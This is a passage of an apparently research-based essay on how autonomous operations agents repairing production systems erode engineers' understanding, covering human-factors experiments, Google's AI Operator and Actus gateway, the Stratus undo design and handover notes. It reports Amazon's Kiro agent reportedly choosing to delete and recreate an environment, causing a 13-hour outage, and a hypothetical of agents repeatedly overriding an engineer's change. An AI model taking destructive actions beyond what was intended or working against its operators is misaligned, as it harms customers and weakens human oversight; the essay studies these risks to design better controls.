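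These accounts show what can happen, but not how often. Three-quarters of Lyu and colleagues' interviewees worked at large technology companies, and people who blog about cognitive debt have probably experienced it or have strong views on it. Tavantzis and colleagues avoid counting how many sources mention each problem because readers might mistake the counts for rates.

Some writers suggest watching reliability figures, such as the average time to recover from an incident, because these should worsen as understanding declines. That may work for teams that do their own repairs. But if an agent restores service in three minutes every time, recovery times will look excellent however little the engineers know. The problem would not appear in the figures until the agent failed and people had to take over.

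### From writing code to repairing systems

All the experiments in this section, and most of the practitioners' accounts, are about writing code. None of the researchers measured what engineers understood after an operations agent had repaired their system. Applying the results to repairs is therefore an inference, and there are reasons to expect the effects could be larger or smaller there.

Engineers could lose more understanding than the participants in these experiments did, because they often take less part in a repair than the participants took in producing their code. Even the heaviest AI users in the experiments wrote prompts, saw the result and decided when it was finished. At autonomy level L3, an agent can diagnose and repair a fault while the engineers are asleep. The next morning, the engineers are more like Oertel and colleagues' participants when they faced unseen code. Those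 participants took more than twice as long to find each error as they did in code they had generated themselves.

However, those participants knew only the unseen program's description, while engineers usually know their system well before an agent changes it. A repair may also change only two or three settings, which a person can learn much faster than a new program. And engineers have always inherited repairs from colleagues on other shifts, so the fair comparison is between an agent's repair and a colleague's. One difference is that a colleague who still works there can answer questions about the repair months later.

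The experiments are least informative about how cognitive debt accumulates. Participants worked for an hour or two on one or two programs and were tested almost immediately afterward. Storey describes cognitive debt as building up across a team over months, as people leave and repairs overlap. Researchers could test this directly by following teams whose agents work at different autonomy levels and asking the engineers every few weeks to predict what a particular change would do to their own system. In the checkout example, the engineer who removed four replicas would have confidently given a wrong answer.

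## Whether engineers still need to understand what agents repair

Cognitive debt does harm only when someone needs the understanding a team has lost. If agents could handle every repair, and every later change that depended on it, engineers could safely forget how checkout works. Some engineers think agents are close to being able to do this. Others expect that people will still have to fix the failures agents can't handle, with less and less practice at making repairs.

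### The case for giving up detailed knowledge

Papapanagiotou and colleagues at Google argue that once AI takes over routine mitigation, trying to preserve manual intervention skills is "counterproductive". They note that engineering organisations hope to quadruple the number of code changes they produce, and that the increase could reach tenfold. Nobody can read that much code line by line, and people who try get tired and approve changes without reading them. They want engineers to review "Designs, Intent, and Policies" instead. Engineers would agree a detailed specification with an AI before it writes any code, set limits on what agents may do, and check the examples of good incident response that Google uses to test its agents. An hour spent on a policy can affect thousands of services, far more than an hour spent learning the settings of checkout alone.

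Google has evidence that AI speeds up incident response. When its engineers received an AI-generated hypothesis about the cause, the average time to mitigation fell by 10%. Dashboards that assemble the relevant evidence cut it by about 44% for the incidents they supported. But people were still in charge of these repairs, so the figures are stronger evidence for using AI to help engineers than for letting their skills decline.

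Boris Tane wants agents to respond to failures before engineers do, and is building a company on the idea. In *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, Tane (2026) argues that alert limits, dashboards and on-call rotations all exist to ration human attention, because until recently only a person could investigate a failure. Agents can investigate every anomaly, even those too minor to wake anyone for. He would have them page an engineer only for something "genuinely novel", with the evidence already gathered. When an agent finds a cause, it would propose a code change with supporting evidence, which the engineer would accept or reject. In version B of the checkout repair, this process would have put the correction into the declared configuration.

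Some people compare agents to compilers, the programs that translate source code into instructions a processor can run. Programmers once wrote those instructions by hand. Few now read them, and hardly anyone wants to go back to writing them. By this reasoning, engineers can ignore the steps an agent took to restore checkout.

Engineers could also ask an agent about a system when they need to, rather than keep the knowledge in their heads. In Anthropic's *Claude on call*, an engineer describes hearing at 10pm that about 44 tests on a new service weren't running. He would once have started an hour-long investigation, but instead he asked Claude, which found that the tests had disappeared when a feature flag (a switch for part of the software) was turned on that morning. This is a single success that the company chose to publish, but it shows why the idea appeals to people on call.

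These arguments are most convincing for frequent, well-understood failures. A team loses very little if nobody remembers the fortieth restart of the same program.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge studied people who supervise automated industrial plants. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), she argued that designers automate what they can and leave the rest to operators. Operators therefore keep the hardest tasks but lose the everyday work that would prepare them for those tasks.

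She described two kinds of operator knowledge that automation weakens. The first is knowledge of how the plant behaves. People recall what they use often, and they learn this by acting on the plant and seeing the result, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute. The second is a current picture of the plant. Manual operators would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing, but someone who has to take over suddenly must act without that picture.

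Suppose eight engineers share 1,000 incidents a year, or 125 each. If an agent takes over 950 of them, each engineer handles about six, all of which were too hard for the agent.

The loss may take years to show. Bainbridge noted a concern that automated plants relied on skills their operators had learned under manual control, and that the next generation would not have those skills. Many engineers who supervise agents today also learned by repairing systems themselves. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in operator training. *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) describes a similar "automation conundrum", in which, as a system becomes more autonomous and reliable, its operators become less aware of it and less able to take over.

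Bainbridge thought only a reliable automatic response could handle failures that develop within seconds. Some of the skills she discussed, such as the timing of manual adjustments, matter less to an engineer typing commands, but her points about knowledge apply more directly.

### Experiments on taking over

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that gives advice based on stored rules. When the system failed, people who were less aware of the situation took longer to make decisions. How much awareness people lost depended on how much control they had kept. The researchers thought the most likely cause was the shift from working actively to processing information passively.

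A later experiment separated awareness from readiness to act. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) compared ten levels of automation in a task where 30 students had to remove targets from a screen before the targets reached its centre. In some trials the automation failed at three random moments, and the students had to work manually for a minute each time. They recovered more slowly if they had been queuing targets for the computer, apparently because they were concentrating on future targets.

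But students understood the state of the task best at four levels where they didn't have to choose the strategy alone. One of those levels also involved queuing targets, so at that level students understood the task well but recovered slowly. An engineer who reads excellent summaries of an agent's work might similarly know what is going on and still be slow to take over.

An experiment with a simulated life-support system is closer to incident response. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, trained 56 engineering students to diagnose faults in the system, order repairs and keep it stable in the meantime. The students worked in five blocks of 40 minutes. One group of 14 worked manually throughout, while the other three groups had an automated aid in all but the first and last blocks. The aid gave its only wrong diagnosis near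 the end of the fourth block.

| Aid | What it did | Average time to identify a fault | Students who accepted the wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Named the fault | 28.3 seconds | 6 of 14 |
| Diagnosis and advice | Also listed the actions to take | 28.5 seconds | 7 of 14 |
| Diagnosis and action | Also carried out the actions once the student agreed | 20.9 seconds | 5 of 14 |

The students had little trouble taking over in the last block. All three groups diagnosed faults about as accurately as they had in the first block. The students whose aid had carried out the actions became slightly worse at keeping the oxygen level in range, while the others improved. Manzey and colleagues describe this effect as weak.

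The wrong diagnosis was a much bigger problem. Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 accepted it, although the researchers had warned them to check. In the manual group, 13 of 14 diagnosed the same fault correctly. Eleven of the 18 had opened every reading they needed to detect the error, but on average the 18 spent less time on each reading than those who weren't misled.

Even so, the aid was worth having on average. Students with an aid diagnosed nearly 100% of faults correctly when it was right and 57% when it was wrong, while the manual group averaged 91%. At those rates, aided students do better overall if the aid is right at least 79% of the time (0.79 + 0.21 × 0.57 ≈ 0.91). This is a rough estimate, because people would probably trust an aid less if it failed that often. The result favours Google's side of the argument, but the remaining mistakes would mostly occur in cases the aid gets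 wrong, which in operations are likely to be the unfamiliar ones.

More automation doesn't always leave people less prepared to take over when it fails. Manzey and colleagues cite an earlier study by Lorenz and others in which people with the most automated aid took over more effectively after it failed. They had apparently spent more time checking its diagnoses, but the groups were under different time pressure, which makes the result hard to interpret.

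All these participants used automation for a few hours at most, so the experiments provide little evidence about skills that fade over years. A better test would give the same staged outage, with agents switched off, to on-call engineers who had worked with agents for a year and to others who had worked for a year without them.

### A failure that agents make worse

Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software incidents, replied to Tane the next day in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026). He expects agents to repair many failures successfully, but worries about complex incidents in which an agent tries a repair without paging anyone and makes things worse. People would join after several failed attempts and have to make sense of the original fault and the agents' changes together. They may even have to contend with agents that keep intervening.

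Suppose a checkout service's database accepts at most 400 connections, and each replica of the service opens as many connections as its limit allows when it starts. One agent doubles the replicas to 12, and another restores the limit to 40 connections per replica. The service now tries to open 480 connections, and the database refuses some of them. An engineer cuts the replicas to 6, but the first agent sees requests still timing out and adds the replicas back. Before she can fix the problem, she has to discover that two agents are involved and what each is reacting to.

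Hochstein predicts this but cites no case where it has happened. He points to the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face as evidence that agents pursue goals in ways people don't expect. He also thinks more capable models will be harder to reason about, which is plausible but unproven.

Google's engineers can pause all agents at once or require approval before they act, which would end the conflict over the replicas. But they would do so during the worst outages, and would then have to make the repairs themselves or judge each one the agents propose. Papapanagiotou and colleagues consider these skills not worth preserving.

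### Whether agents recognise cases beyond them

Tane's proposal depends on agents handing over in time. Google's agent does so when it can't find a root cause or when the case falls outside its safe operating limits. Ordinary software can enforce those limits, but recognising a wrong diagnosis is harder, because an agent that has settled on the wrong cause treats it as the right one. Clark and colleagues saw agents do this repeatedly in SREGym. Google's paper also describes an incident that its agent misdiagnosed and failed to mitigate. A second model criticised the agent's reasoning and filed a bug, too late to help with that incident, though it may help with the next.

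In the example with 1,000 incidents, 50 were beyond the agent. If it recognised 80% of those, it would hand 40 to engineers before changing anything and 10 after failed repairs. A company could estimate its own rate by replaying incidents with known causes on a test system and counting how often the agent hands over before making changes. It should also count needless handovers, because otherwise an agent that pages someone every time would get a perfect score. If handovers after failed repairs were rare even for unfamiliar faults, Hochstein's scenario would be much less worrying.

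Tane suggests a simpler trial, in which a team gives an agent its noisiest alert for two weeks and counts how often the engineers reach a conclusion the agent missed. This is an easy way to start, but by "noisiest" he means the alert that everyone already dismisses without reading, so it will seldom involve a fault the agent can't handle.

### Whether an explanation arrives in time

Agents can produce explanations quickly. Google gives its alert-enrichment agents about two minutes to gather evidence and suggest possible causes. Engineers may need longer to understand the explanations. If they took 15 to 30 minutes, as Bainbridge's operators did, that could be most of a typical outage, although someone who already knows the service should need less time.

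Pilots in a flight simulation performed worse when they had to request advice from an expert system, according to *Information Presentation for Expert Systems in Future Fighter Aircraft* (Endsley and Kiris, 1993). When the advice appeared automatically, they did better than with no advice. Asking should hinder an on-call engineer less, because the engineer usually has minutes rather than seconds and can ask questions in plain language. The same report cites a 1985 study by Hall, in which people who had received a detailed description of how an expert system worked needed fewer questions to find out why it had made a diagnosis. Explanations on demand may therefore work best for people who already understand part of the system.

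Prior knowledge also helps engineers notice when an explanation is wrong. An engineer who knows checkout's usual traffic would immediately doubt the agent's explanation in version A, while someone who knows nothing about the service might not think to check it.

Staged outages could show how much it matters that engineers already understand an agent's repairs. One group of engineers would have followed the repairs for several months, while another would rely on asking the agent questions. Researchers would plant errors in some of the agent's answers. If both groups restored service equally fast and caught equally many errors, there would be little reason to make engineers study repairs in advance.

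### Whether agents are like compilers

A programming language's rules define what each program should do, and a compiler's output is correct if it behaves as those rules require. People can therefore test a compiler on many programs and then rely on it, apart from the occasional bug. An operations agent told only to restore checkout has no such rules, so versions A and B would both count as correct.

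People also maintain different things in the two cases. Programmers edit the source code, recompile it and discard the old output, but after version A, the 12 replicas and the 10-second timeout are part of the system that engineers and agents will change next.

The comparison with compilers works better for deployment, because the declared configuration specifies the result and engineers rarely need to watch the deployment tool produce it. Agents would be closer to compilers if they made all lasting changes through the configuration files, but someone would still have to decide what those files should contain. Bainbridge observed that if people can fully specify a decision, a computer can make it faster than they can check it, so the computer will act on any mistake in the specification before anyone catches it.

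A fair test would be to give an agent the same incident many times and check each repair against written requirements, such as surviving the next deployment. If nearly every repair met them, engineers could reasonably ignore how the agent made the repairs. Current agents are far from that standard, and from the reliability most programmers expect of a compiler. Even the best agent in Fu and colleagues' tests failed more than a third of the time.

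### What a policy reviewer needs to know

Suppose a reviewer at the shop receives two proposed rules. One lets agents run up to 12 checkout replicas, and the other lets them set up to 40 connections per replica. Each rule looks safe by itself, since 12 × 20 and 6 × 40 both come to 240 connections. Together they permit 480, which is more than the database accepts. The reviewer can spot this without having followed any repair, but she has to know that both settings count toward the same database connection limit.

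Bainbridge doubted that people could supervise decisions they couldn't follow. She thought they could judge only at a "meta-level" whether a decision seemed acceptable, and asked on what basis they would do so if the computer was there because human judgement was inadequate. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) draws on her work to argue that unskilled monitors would not know what to look for. Policy reviewers have an easier job than plant monitors because they can take their time, run tests and ask colleagues, but they still need to know which questions to ask.

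Google's own method relies on people with this knowledge. Human experts verify the best data it uses to evaluate agents. On-call engineers supply some of that data by confirming or correcting a suggested description of how they mitigated an incident. The agent's reasoning also follows examples of how experts investigated earlier incidents. As agents take over more of the work, people will produce fewer new examples, and perhaps fewer people will be able to judge them.

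Researchers could plant gaps like the one above in policies. If reviewers who no longer handled incidents found as many gaps as those who still did, Google's case for moving people away from manual work would be much stronger.

### Understanding enough to intervene

Engineers can intervene safely without knowing every detail. In the earlier example, the engineer who removed four replicas would have avoided an outage if she had known that each replica supplied 20 connections and that checkout needed 200. She did not need to know the commands from the first two repairs. In general, an engineer who steps in needs to know how to stop the agents, what they recently changed, which limits the service depends on, and what state it can safely return to. She also needs to know the service well enough to recognise an implausible explanation.

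Finding a safe state to return to may become harder as agents write more code. Papapanagiotou and colleagues warn that when dozens of changes are made in quick succession, a rollback can also remove security patches and other fixes made in between. They recommend switching off only the faulty part with a feature flag, or having AI write a targeted fix. But to choose which flag to switch off, an engineer has to know which part is faulty and what else relies on it, which a rollback doesn't require. Agents could therefore reduce how often engineers need to intervene but increase how much they need to understand when they do.

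The amount of knowledge worth keeping also depends on the service. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown where it is simple and cheap. A shop could switch off its product recommendations and wait for a specialist, but it loses sales every minute that checkout is down, so it has good reason to keep a few engineers who can repair checkout themselves. Google's agent already acts alone on minor incidents, while an engineer has to approve its mitigations for critical operations. Those engineers must be able to tell a good mitigation from a bad one, which until now they have learned largely by handling incidents.

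## Designing agents whose repairs engineers can follow

Before an incident starts, engineers choose which actions an agent may take and what it must leave behind. These choices largely determine how legible a repair will be. The table lists six of them in the order they come up during a repair.

| Design choice | Question it helps to answer | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A catalogue of named actions | What changed? | The agent can't make a repair that nobody foresaw |
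| A dry run | What state will the system be in? | A short delay, and a preview that someone may have to read |
| One change at a time | Why did it work? | A wait after each change, often during the outage |
| Undoing failed attempts | What changed, and what state is the system in? | Time to undo, and no actions that are impossible to reverse |
| Updating the declared configuration | What state is the system in, and how can we alter it? | Review, and a hold on other deployments |
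| A short handover | All four, especially why | Reading time for each engineer |

### From proposal to handover

An agent with a general command line can do almost anything, and engineers then have to work out what each command did. A catalogue limits the agent to named actions, such as "set checkout's connection limit to a value from 20 to 40". Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) took a step in this direction in *STRATUS* with an agent of the same name, which Clark and colleagues later tested in SREGym. Stratus runs one Kubernetes command at a time and rejects chained commands, because nobody could check the safety of every possible combination. It also blocks commands that open an interactive session. Without these rules, about 10% of its commands would have made it hang. A catalogue makes an agent less flexible, since the agent has to call a person whenever no listed action fits the fault.

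In a Kubernetes dry run, the server processes the command and returns the result without saving it. For checkout, this would confirm that the limit will become 40, but not that customers will be able to pay. Nolan also recommends comparing the resources an action will use with those available. That comparison would catch a plan to run twelve replicas with 40 connections each, because the total is more than the database accepts. Nolan cites a case at Slack, where engineers missed a critical warning about their internet address settings because they were working through Terraform. A preview therefore has to pass on any warnings from the systems underneath.

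If an agent changes one setting, waits, and sees checkout recover, engineers have fair evidence that the setting mattered, although the fault could have ended by itself during the wait. The waits add up, so testing three ideas with a three-minute wait for each takes nine minutes. When two settings work only as a pair, the agent has to change both and treat them as one action.

In version A of the checkout repair, the agent left the longer timeout in place although it had barely helped. If the agent had returned it to 2 seconds before adding replicas, the engineers would have had one lasting change to understand instead of two. To undo changes this way, an agent has to save each old value and restore the values in reverse order. But undoing a change can remove a partial benefit. For example, if the longer timeout let a few more customers pay, those customers would be unable to pay while the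 agent tried its next idea.

Once checkout works, the agent should propose the same change to the declared configuration. Customers are no longer waiting, so the proposal can go through normal review, but the team has to hold other checkout deployments until someone accepts it. A named engineer should take responsibility for the change. The Linux kernel project has a similar rule for code, according to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming. Contributors must label AI-assisted work, and an agent may not add the "Signed-off-by" line that certifies a developer's identity.

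The handover should fit on one screen, with links to the evidence. It should also list the causes the agent ruled out, so that nobody investigates them again. Specific recommendations tend to make people worse at thinking of alternatives, so Nolan suggests writing that something has caused this problem before, and explaining how to check for it, rather than asserting that it is the cause now.

### Google's AI Operator and Actus

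AI Operator is the agent that responds first to production alerts at Google. According to Papapanagiotou and colleagues, it runs several investigations in parallel, decides on a cause and selects a mitigation. The on-call engineer can read its reasoning as it works, comment on any step and redirect it.

AI Operator doesn't carry out the mitigation itself. It sends a request to Actus, a separate gateway that handles all changes agents make to production:

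1. **Planning.** Actus offers a filtered list of tools, such as moving traffic or adding capacity. When AI Operator requests one, Actus fills in the details and produces a plan that software can verify.
2. **Safety checks.** Actus performs a dry run, confirms that the action targets an open incident, and looks for other actions already under way.
3. **Authority.** If AI Operator has asked to act alone but the risk score is high or production looks abnormal, Actus sends the plan to an engineer for approval. Google's risk assessment considers current deployments, other incidents and the time of day. Taking a site out of service may be safe at night and dangerous during a regional peak.
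4. **Follow-up.** Actus keeps checking the infrastructure to see whether the mitigation succeeded.
5. **Pausing.** Engineers have a "Red Button" that can pause all agent actions in progress, block new ones, or withdraw permission to act alone everywhere at once.

The separation lets Google replace the language model without changing the rules for what it may do. It also makes the agents' actions easier to follow, because engineers who learn how Actus works know the limits of every agent that uses it, and each plan lists exactly what will change.

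The checks show much less about why a repair works. Version A could well pass all of them, because adding capacity is one of the tools Papapanagiotou and colleagues mention, the checkout incident is open, and a dry run would correctly predict twelve replicas. An action can belong to an open incident and still be taken for the wrong reason. Google reports that AI Operator has run on thousands of incidents, but gives no success rate.

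### Undoing and retrying in Stratus

Stratus divides the work among four agents, which detect, diagnose, mitigate and undo. Ordinary program logic decides which one runs next. Before the mitigation agent changes anything, it records the current state of the system and measures how bad the failure is:

severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service commitments + w₃ × unhealthy machines

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are positive numbers, and a complete crash has infinite severity. The agent then carries out its plan, which may contain up to 20 commands, and measures severity again. If severity has risen, the undo agent restores the recorded state. If it has stayed the same or fallen, the changes stay in place.

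Chen and colleagues give the example of an agent that stops a program, installs a faulty version and restarts it. Severity rises from 15 to 24 and then to 30, so Stratus undoes everything and severity returns to 15. When an agent moves work off a machine, severity may rise from 12 to 18 and then fall to 9, so Stratus keeps the change.

The researchers use this rule to prove "transactional no-regression", which means that after Stratus finishes or undoes a plan, severity is no higher than when Stratus first detected the failure. The proof assumes that only one agent changes the system at a time, that undo restores the earlier state exactly, and that plans have a maximum length. To make undo possible, Stratus refuses destructive actions or replaces them, for instance by moving a file to a backup instead of deleting it.

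The guarantee doesn't cover what happens during a plan. In the faulty installation, customers would experience the severity of 30 even though the agents' official record shows 15 both before and after. The researchers also acknowledge that an action is difficult to undo perfectly when it affects an application's own data or an outside system. For example, an agent can restore a setting, but it can't recall an email to customers. An engineer who changes the system while Stratus is working might lose her change if Stratus then restores the earlier state.

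Chen and colleagues tested Stratus with GPT-4o on mitigation problems from AIOpsLab and ITBench. They also removed its ability to retry or to undo.

| Version of Stratus | AIOpsLab problems solved | Average time on AIOpsLab | ITBench problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 9 of 13 | 13.5 minutes | 9 of 18 |
| One attempt only | 2 of 13 | 1.2 minutes | 2 of 18 |
| Retries without undo | 3 of 13 | 20.4 minutes | 9 of 18 |

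Stratus solved more of the 13 AIOpsLab problems than the best competing agent, which solved 6 in an average of 3.7 minutes, but it took over three times as long. Without undo, Stratus worked for longer and solved a third as many problems, because each new attempt started from the mess the last one had left. The size of undo's benefit is uncertain because the test used only 13 problems and a model that newer ones have since surpassed.

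On ITBench, undo made no difference to the score because a restart was enough to clear the alert in eight of the problems. Chen and colleagues warn that restarting might not work on real faults, and that without undo, side effects that set off no alert could build up unnoticed.

### Safe changes that nobody can explain

A repair can satisfy the no-regression rule and still leave engineers with the wrong explanation. Suppose all three weights are 1 and the checkout outage causes one alert and one broken service commitment, for a severity of 2. In version A, the longer timeout leaves severity at 2, so the rule would allow the change to stand. In the tests, Stratus returned to the original state before each new attempt, so it would probably have removed the longer timeout. Doubling the replicas then reduces severity to 0, which the rule also allows. Stratus never has to establish that the connection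 limit was too low.

Being able to reverse a repair is also of limited use, because doing so usually restores the broken state. Undoing version A, for example, brings the outage back. The engineer needs a way to reach a better state, which an undo command can't provide.

The undo steps also go out of date. If a colleague later sets up a new service that uses the database's spare connections, restoring an old checkout setting could take those connections away from the new service. The engineer has to know what now depends on the setting, which the agent couldn't have recorded when it made the repair.

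Undoing a failed attempt can remove useful information. Chen and colleagues write that an undone plan leaves no trace in the sequence of states other agents see. This is good for the running system, but the failed attempt was also an experiment, and the agent should log its result. For example, if a longer timeout barely helped, slow requests were probably not the whole problem.

### The AWS disruption of December 2025

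In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's own AI coding agent, had caused an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud computing business. Jacobs, in *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages*, summarises the account, which came from four people familiar with the matter. In mid-December, AWS engineers let Kiro make changes without human intervention, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment" of a system that customers use to explore their costs. The interruption lasted 13 hours and affected part of mainland China. A senior employee called the outages involving AI tools "small but entirely foreseeable".

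The newspaper also reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer using them and gave them that engineer's permissions. According to The Decoder, the engineers did not need a second person's approval, which AWS normally required.

Amazon disputes that AI was the cause. In its published reply, it blames user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and says the same problem could arise with any developer tool or a manual action. The disruption affected only AWS Cost Explorer, in one of 39 regions, and Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. Amazon also denies the Financial Times's claim that a second event affected AWS. According to The Decoder, Amazon told the newspaper that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default.

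The two accounts are partly compatible. Overly broad permissions could explain why Kiro was able to delete an environment, but not why it chose to. Amazon didn't say in its reply whether Kiro deleted the environment, which leaves open the question an engineer would most want to ask about the repair.

Amazon has since introduced mandatory peer review for production access. A colleague reviewing the engineer's access might have noticed that the role was too broad, and one reviewing the plan might have asked why Kiro needed to delete the environment and whether a smaller change would do. To ask that, she would have needed a plan that listed what would be deleted and how long rebuilding it would take. If she had seen only a routine-looking command, she might have approved it, as most testers in Anthropic's experiment did with far more obviously dangerous commands.

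Peer review takes the time of a second engineer, who may be asleep. Waiting an hour for her would have done little harm compared with a 13-hour interruption to a tool that displays costs, but the same wait would be expensive if checkout had failed. A catalogue of permitted actions that left out deleting an environment would have prevented the deletion without waking anyone. Stratus, for example, is not allowed to delete a namespace, a group of related resources in Kubernetes.

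### Weighing speed against legibility

Tools that inform engineers can speed up repairs without making them harder to follow. Google's AI-generated hypotheses cut time to mitigation by 10% in A/B tests, which compare incidents with and without the tool. Each hypothesis comes with steps to verify it. The dashboards that produced the cut of about 44% run more than a hundred specialised checks.

These figures come from Google, which doesn't report an A/B test for the dashboards, and the incidents they support may be easier to speed up than others. Still, the larger cut would be expected if Nolan is right that helping people understand how a system is behaving is often more useful than suggesting a cause.

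An agent that acts alone can be faster still. Suppose an outage would last 30 minutes without AI. At Google's rates, a hypothesis would shorten it to 27 minutes and a dashboard to about 17. If an agent acting alone needed 5 minutes and the outage cost $100 a minute, the agent would save $1,200 compared with the dashboard. A second 30-minute outage, caused by a repair that nobody understood, would cost $3,000. The agent would therefore be cheaper unless it raised the chance of a second outage by more than 40 percentage points, but versions A and B make a second outage certain.

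But a company rarely has to give up all of that speed. The dry run, the waiting and the undoing happen during the outage, while the agent can write the handover and propose the configuration change after customers can pay again. A repair can therefore be both fast and legible, provided that someone finishes the work.

The Kiro team leaves most changes to people. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026), by a developer on the team, describes an agent that investigates alarms for the service behind Kiro. Reads, which change nothing, make up 96.9% of the agent's tool calls, and the team can require approval for the rest. The agent has read-only access to AWS accounts.

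In Somarouthu's main example, an alarm went off at 2:33 on a Sunday morning because a model's responses were stalling. After 13 minutes and 35 seconds, the agent had posted a diagnosis with a recommended next step. It had narrowed the cause to a software bug or a change in capacity and ruled out the other explanations. It linked each claim to the query behind it. The engineer read the result and decided what to do.

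This design avoids most unexplained changes because a person knows about each important one and has evidence for it. It also lets the agent do analysis that people would skip. In another incident, the agent traced 96.5% of the errors in a new model's service to two of the isolated groups of servers that handle requests, although the whole service had seemed short of capacity.

However, the percentage of reads is a weak measure of safety. About 31 in 1,000 tool calls would not be reads, and a single call can delete an environment. Somarouthu works on the product he describes and doesn't say how often its diagnoses are wrong. An engineer who only has to type one sentence at 2:46 in the morning may accept a wrong diagnosis, as many students did in Manzey and colleagues' experiment.

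The agent's knowledge comes from files that engineers can read, including 107 playbooks. The agent loads a full playbook only when it matches the ticket. After an unfamiliar incident, the agent drafts a new playbook and an engineer reviews it. This gives the team a reason to study the repair while it is fresh. Corrections go into every later session, so a bad one can spread. Somarouthu admits that the process for storing lessons once accepted whatever text was pending.

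### Explaining a change before it becomes permanent

A team could require an engineer to explain an agent's repair before it enters the declared configuration. The agent would still restore service immediately, because the requirement would apply only to lasting changes.

The closest experiment is in *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (Sankaranarayanan, 2026). Its 78 participants, who were students and recent graduates of coding courses, built a program with a tool they had not used professionally. One group worked without AI, another used it freely, and a third had to explain the AI's code before adding it to their program. A second AI model graded each explanation from 1 to 5. Participants needed at least a 3, which meant explaining why the code worked. After a lower grade, the model asked guiding questions and the participant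 tried again.

The two AI groups produced equally good programs. They then had 30 minutes to do a maintenance task without AI, and 77% of those who had used it freely failed, compared with 39% of those who had to explain the code. The participants were novices working on new code. On-call engineers already know their systems, so they may gain less from explaining code.

A working repair can't take the place of the explanation. After their Copilot study, Qiao and colleagues recommended assessing comprehension separately from correctness.

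The check also has to test whether the explanation is true. An engineer could write that demand had outgrown six replicas, so requests queued for connections, and that adding replicas supplied more connections. Because this describes a cause and its effect, a grader without the traffic figures might well pass it even if it were false. A prediction would be harder to fake. If an engineer can predict the effect of removing two replicas, and a calculation or a test system confirms the prediction, she probably understands enough to change the service safely.

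The time required seems manageable. If an agent repaired 950 incidents a year and each explanation took five minutes, eight engineers would spend about 10 hours each per year. The actual time should be lower, because a restart leaves no lasting change to explain. The greater risk is that engineers will paste in the agent's own explanation once the rule becomes routine. A team could reduce this risk by asking for explanations only when a change affects a shared limit or a critical service.

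For other repairs, a lower standard may be enough. In *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (2026), a study of AI-assisted software development, one practitioner proposes "operational explainability". Under this standard, engineers don't have to understand everything in advance, as long as they can diagnose the system and reconstruct how it works when they need to. This suits a minor service that can stay down while someone reads the logs, but works less well for checkout.

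An agent can also leave a small part of the work to the engineer. Claude Code has a learning mode in which the developer writes short, important pieces of the program herself, although *Vibe Coding* notes that nobody has evaluated whether this closes the gap in comprehension. During a repair, the agent could similarly restore the running system and let an engineer write the one-line change to the files.

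### A legible repair of checkout

In another version of the same outage, the on-call engineer approves each change because checkout is a critical service. The agent's first idea is wrong.

| Time | What happens | Running system |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | The alert fires | 6 replicas × 20 connections, timeout 2 s |
| 14:03 | The engineer approves a longer timeout | 6 × 20, timeout 10 s |
| 14:06 | Few more requests succeed, so the agent restores the old timeout | 6 × 20, timeout 2 s |
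| 14:08 | The agent compares the last two deployments and finds the reduced limit. A dry run predicts 240 connections, within the database's maximum of 400 | No change |
| 14:09 | The engineer approves restoring the limit | 6 × 40, timeout 2 s |
| 14:12 | Checkout has worked for three minutes and the alert has cleared. The agent proposes the same limit for the declared configuration and writes its handover note | No change |

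The note reads:

> **Checkout works again, but the repair is temporary until someone merges the configuration change.** The last deployment cut the connection limit from 40 to 20 per replica, which left six replicas with 120 connections when checkout needs 200 (links: deployment comparison, connection graph). At 14:09 the agent raised the limit on the running system back to 40. It also tried a 10-second timeout and set it back to 2 seconds. The agent ruled out higher demand, because traffic is flat, and a bad machine, because all six replicas had the same errors (links: traffic graph, error counts). It doesn't know why the deployment lowered the limit, so the deployment's author should be consulted before the merge. The files still have a limit of 20, so deploying checkout before the merge will bring the outage back. Any later change needs to keep replicas × limit between 200 and 400, and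 going back to a limit of 20 with six replicas will cause another outage.

An engineer can read this in about a minute. The next morning, the colleague responsible for checkout asks the author of the deployment about the limit and learns that he copied it from a test system by mistake. Before she merges the change, she answers a question on the team's form about what would happen if someone removed two replicas. She writes that the remaining four would have only 160 connections between them, so checkout would fail. She then merges and deploys the change, and the files and the running system both have six replicas with 40 connections each.
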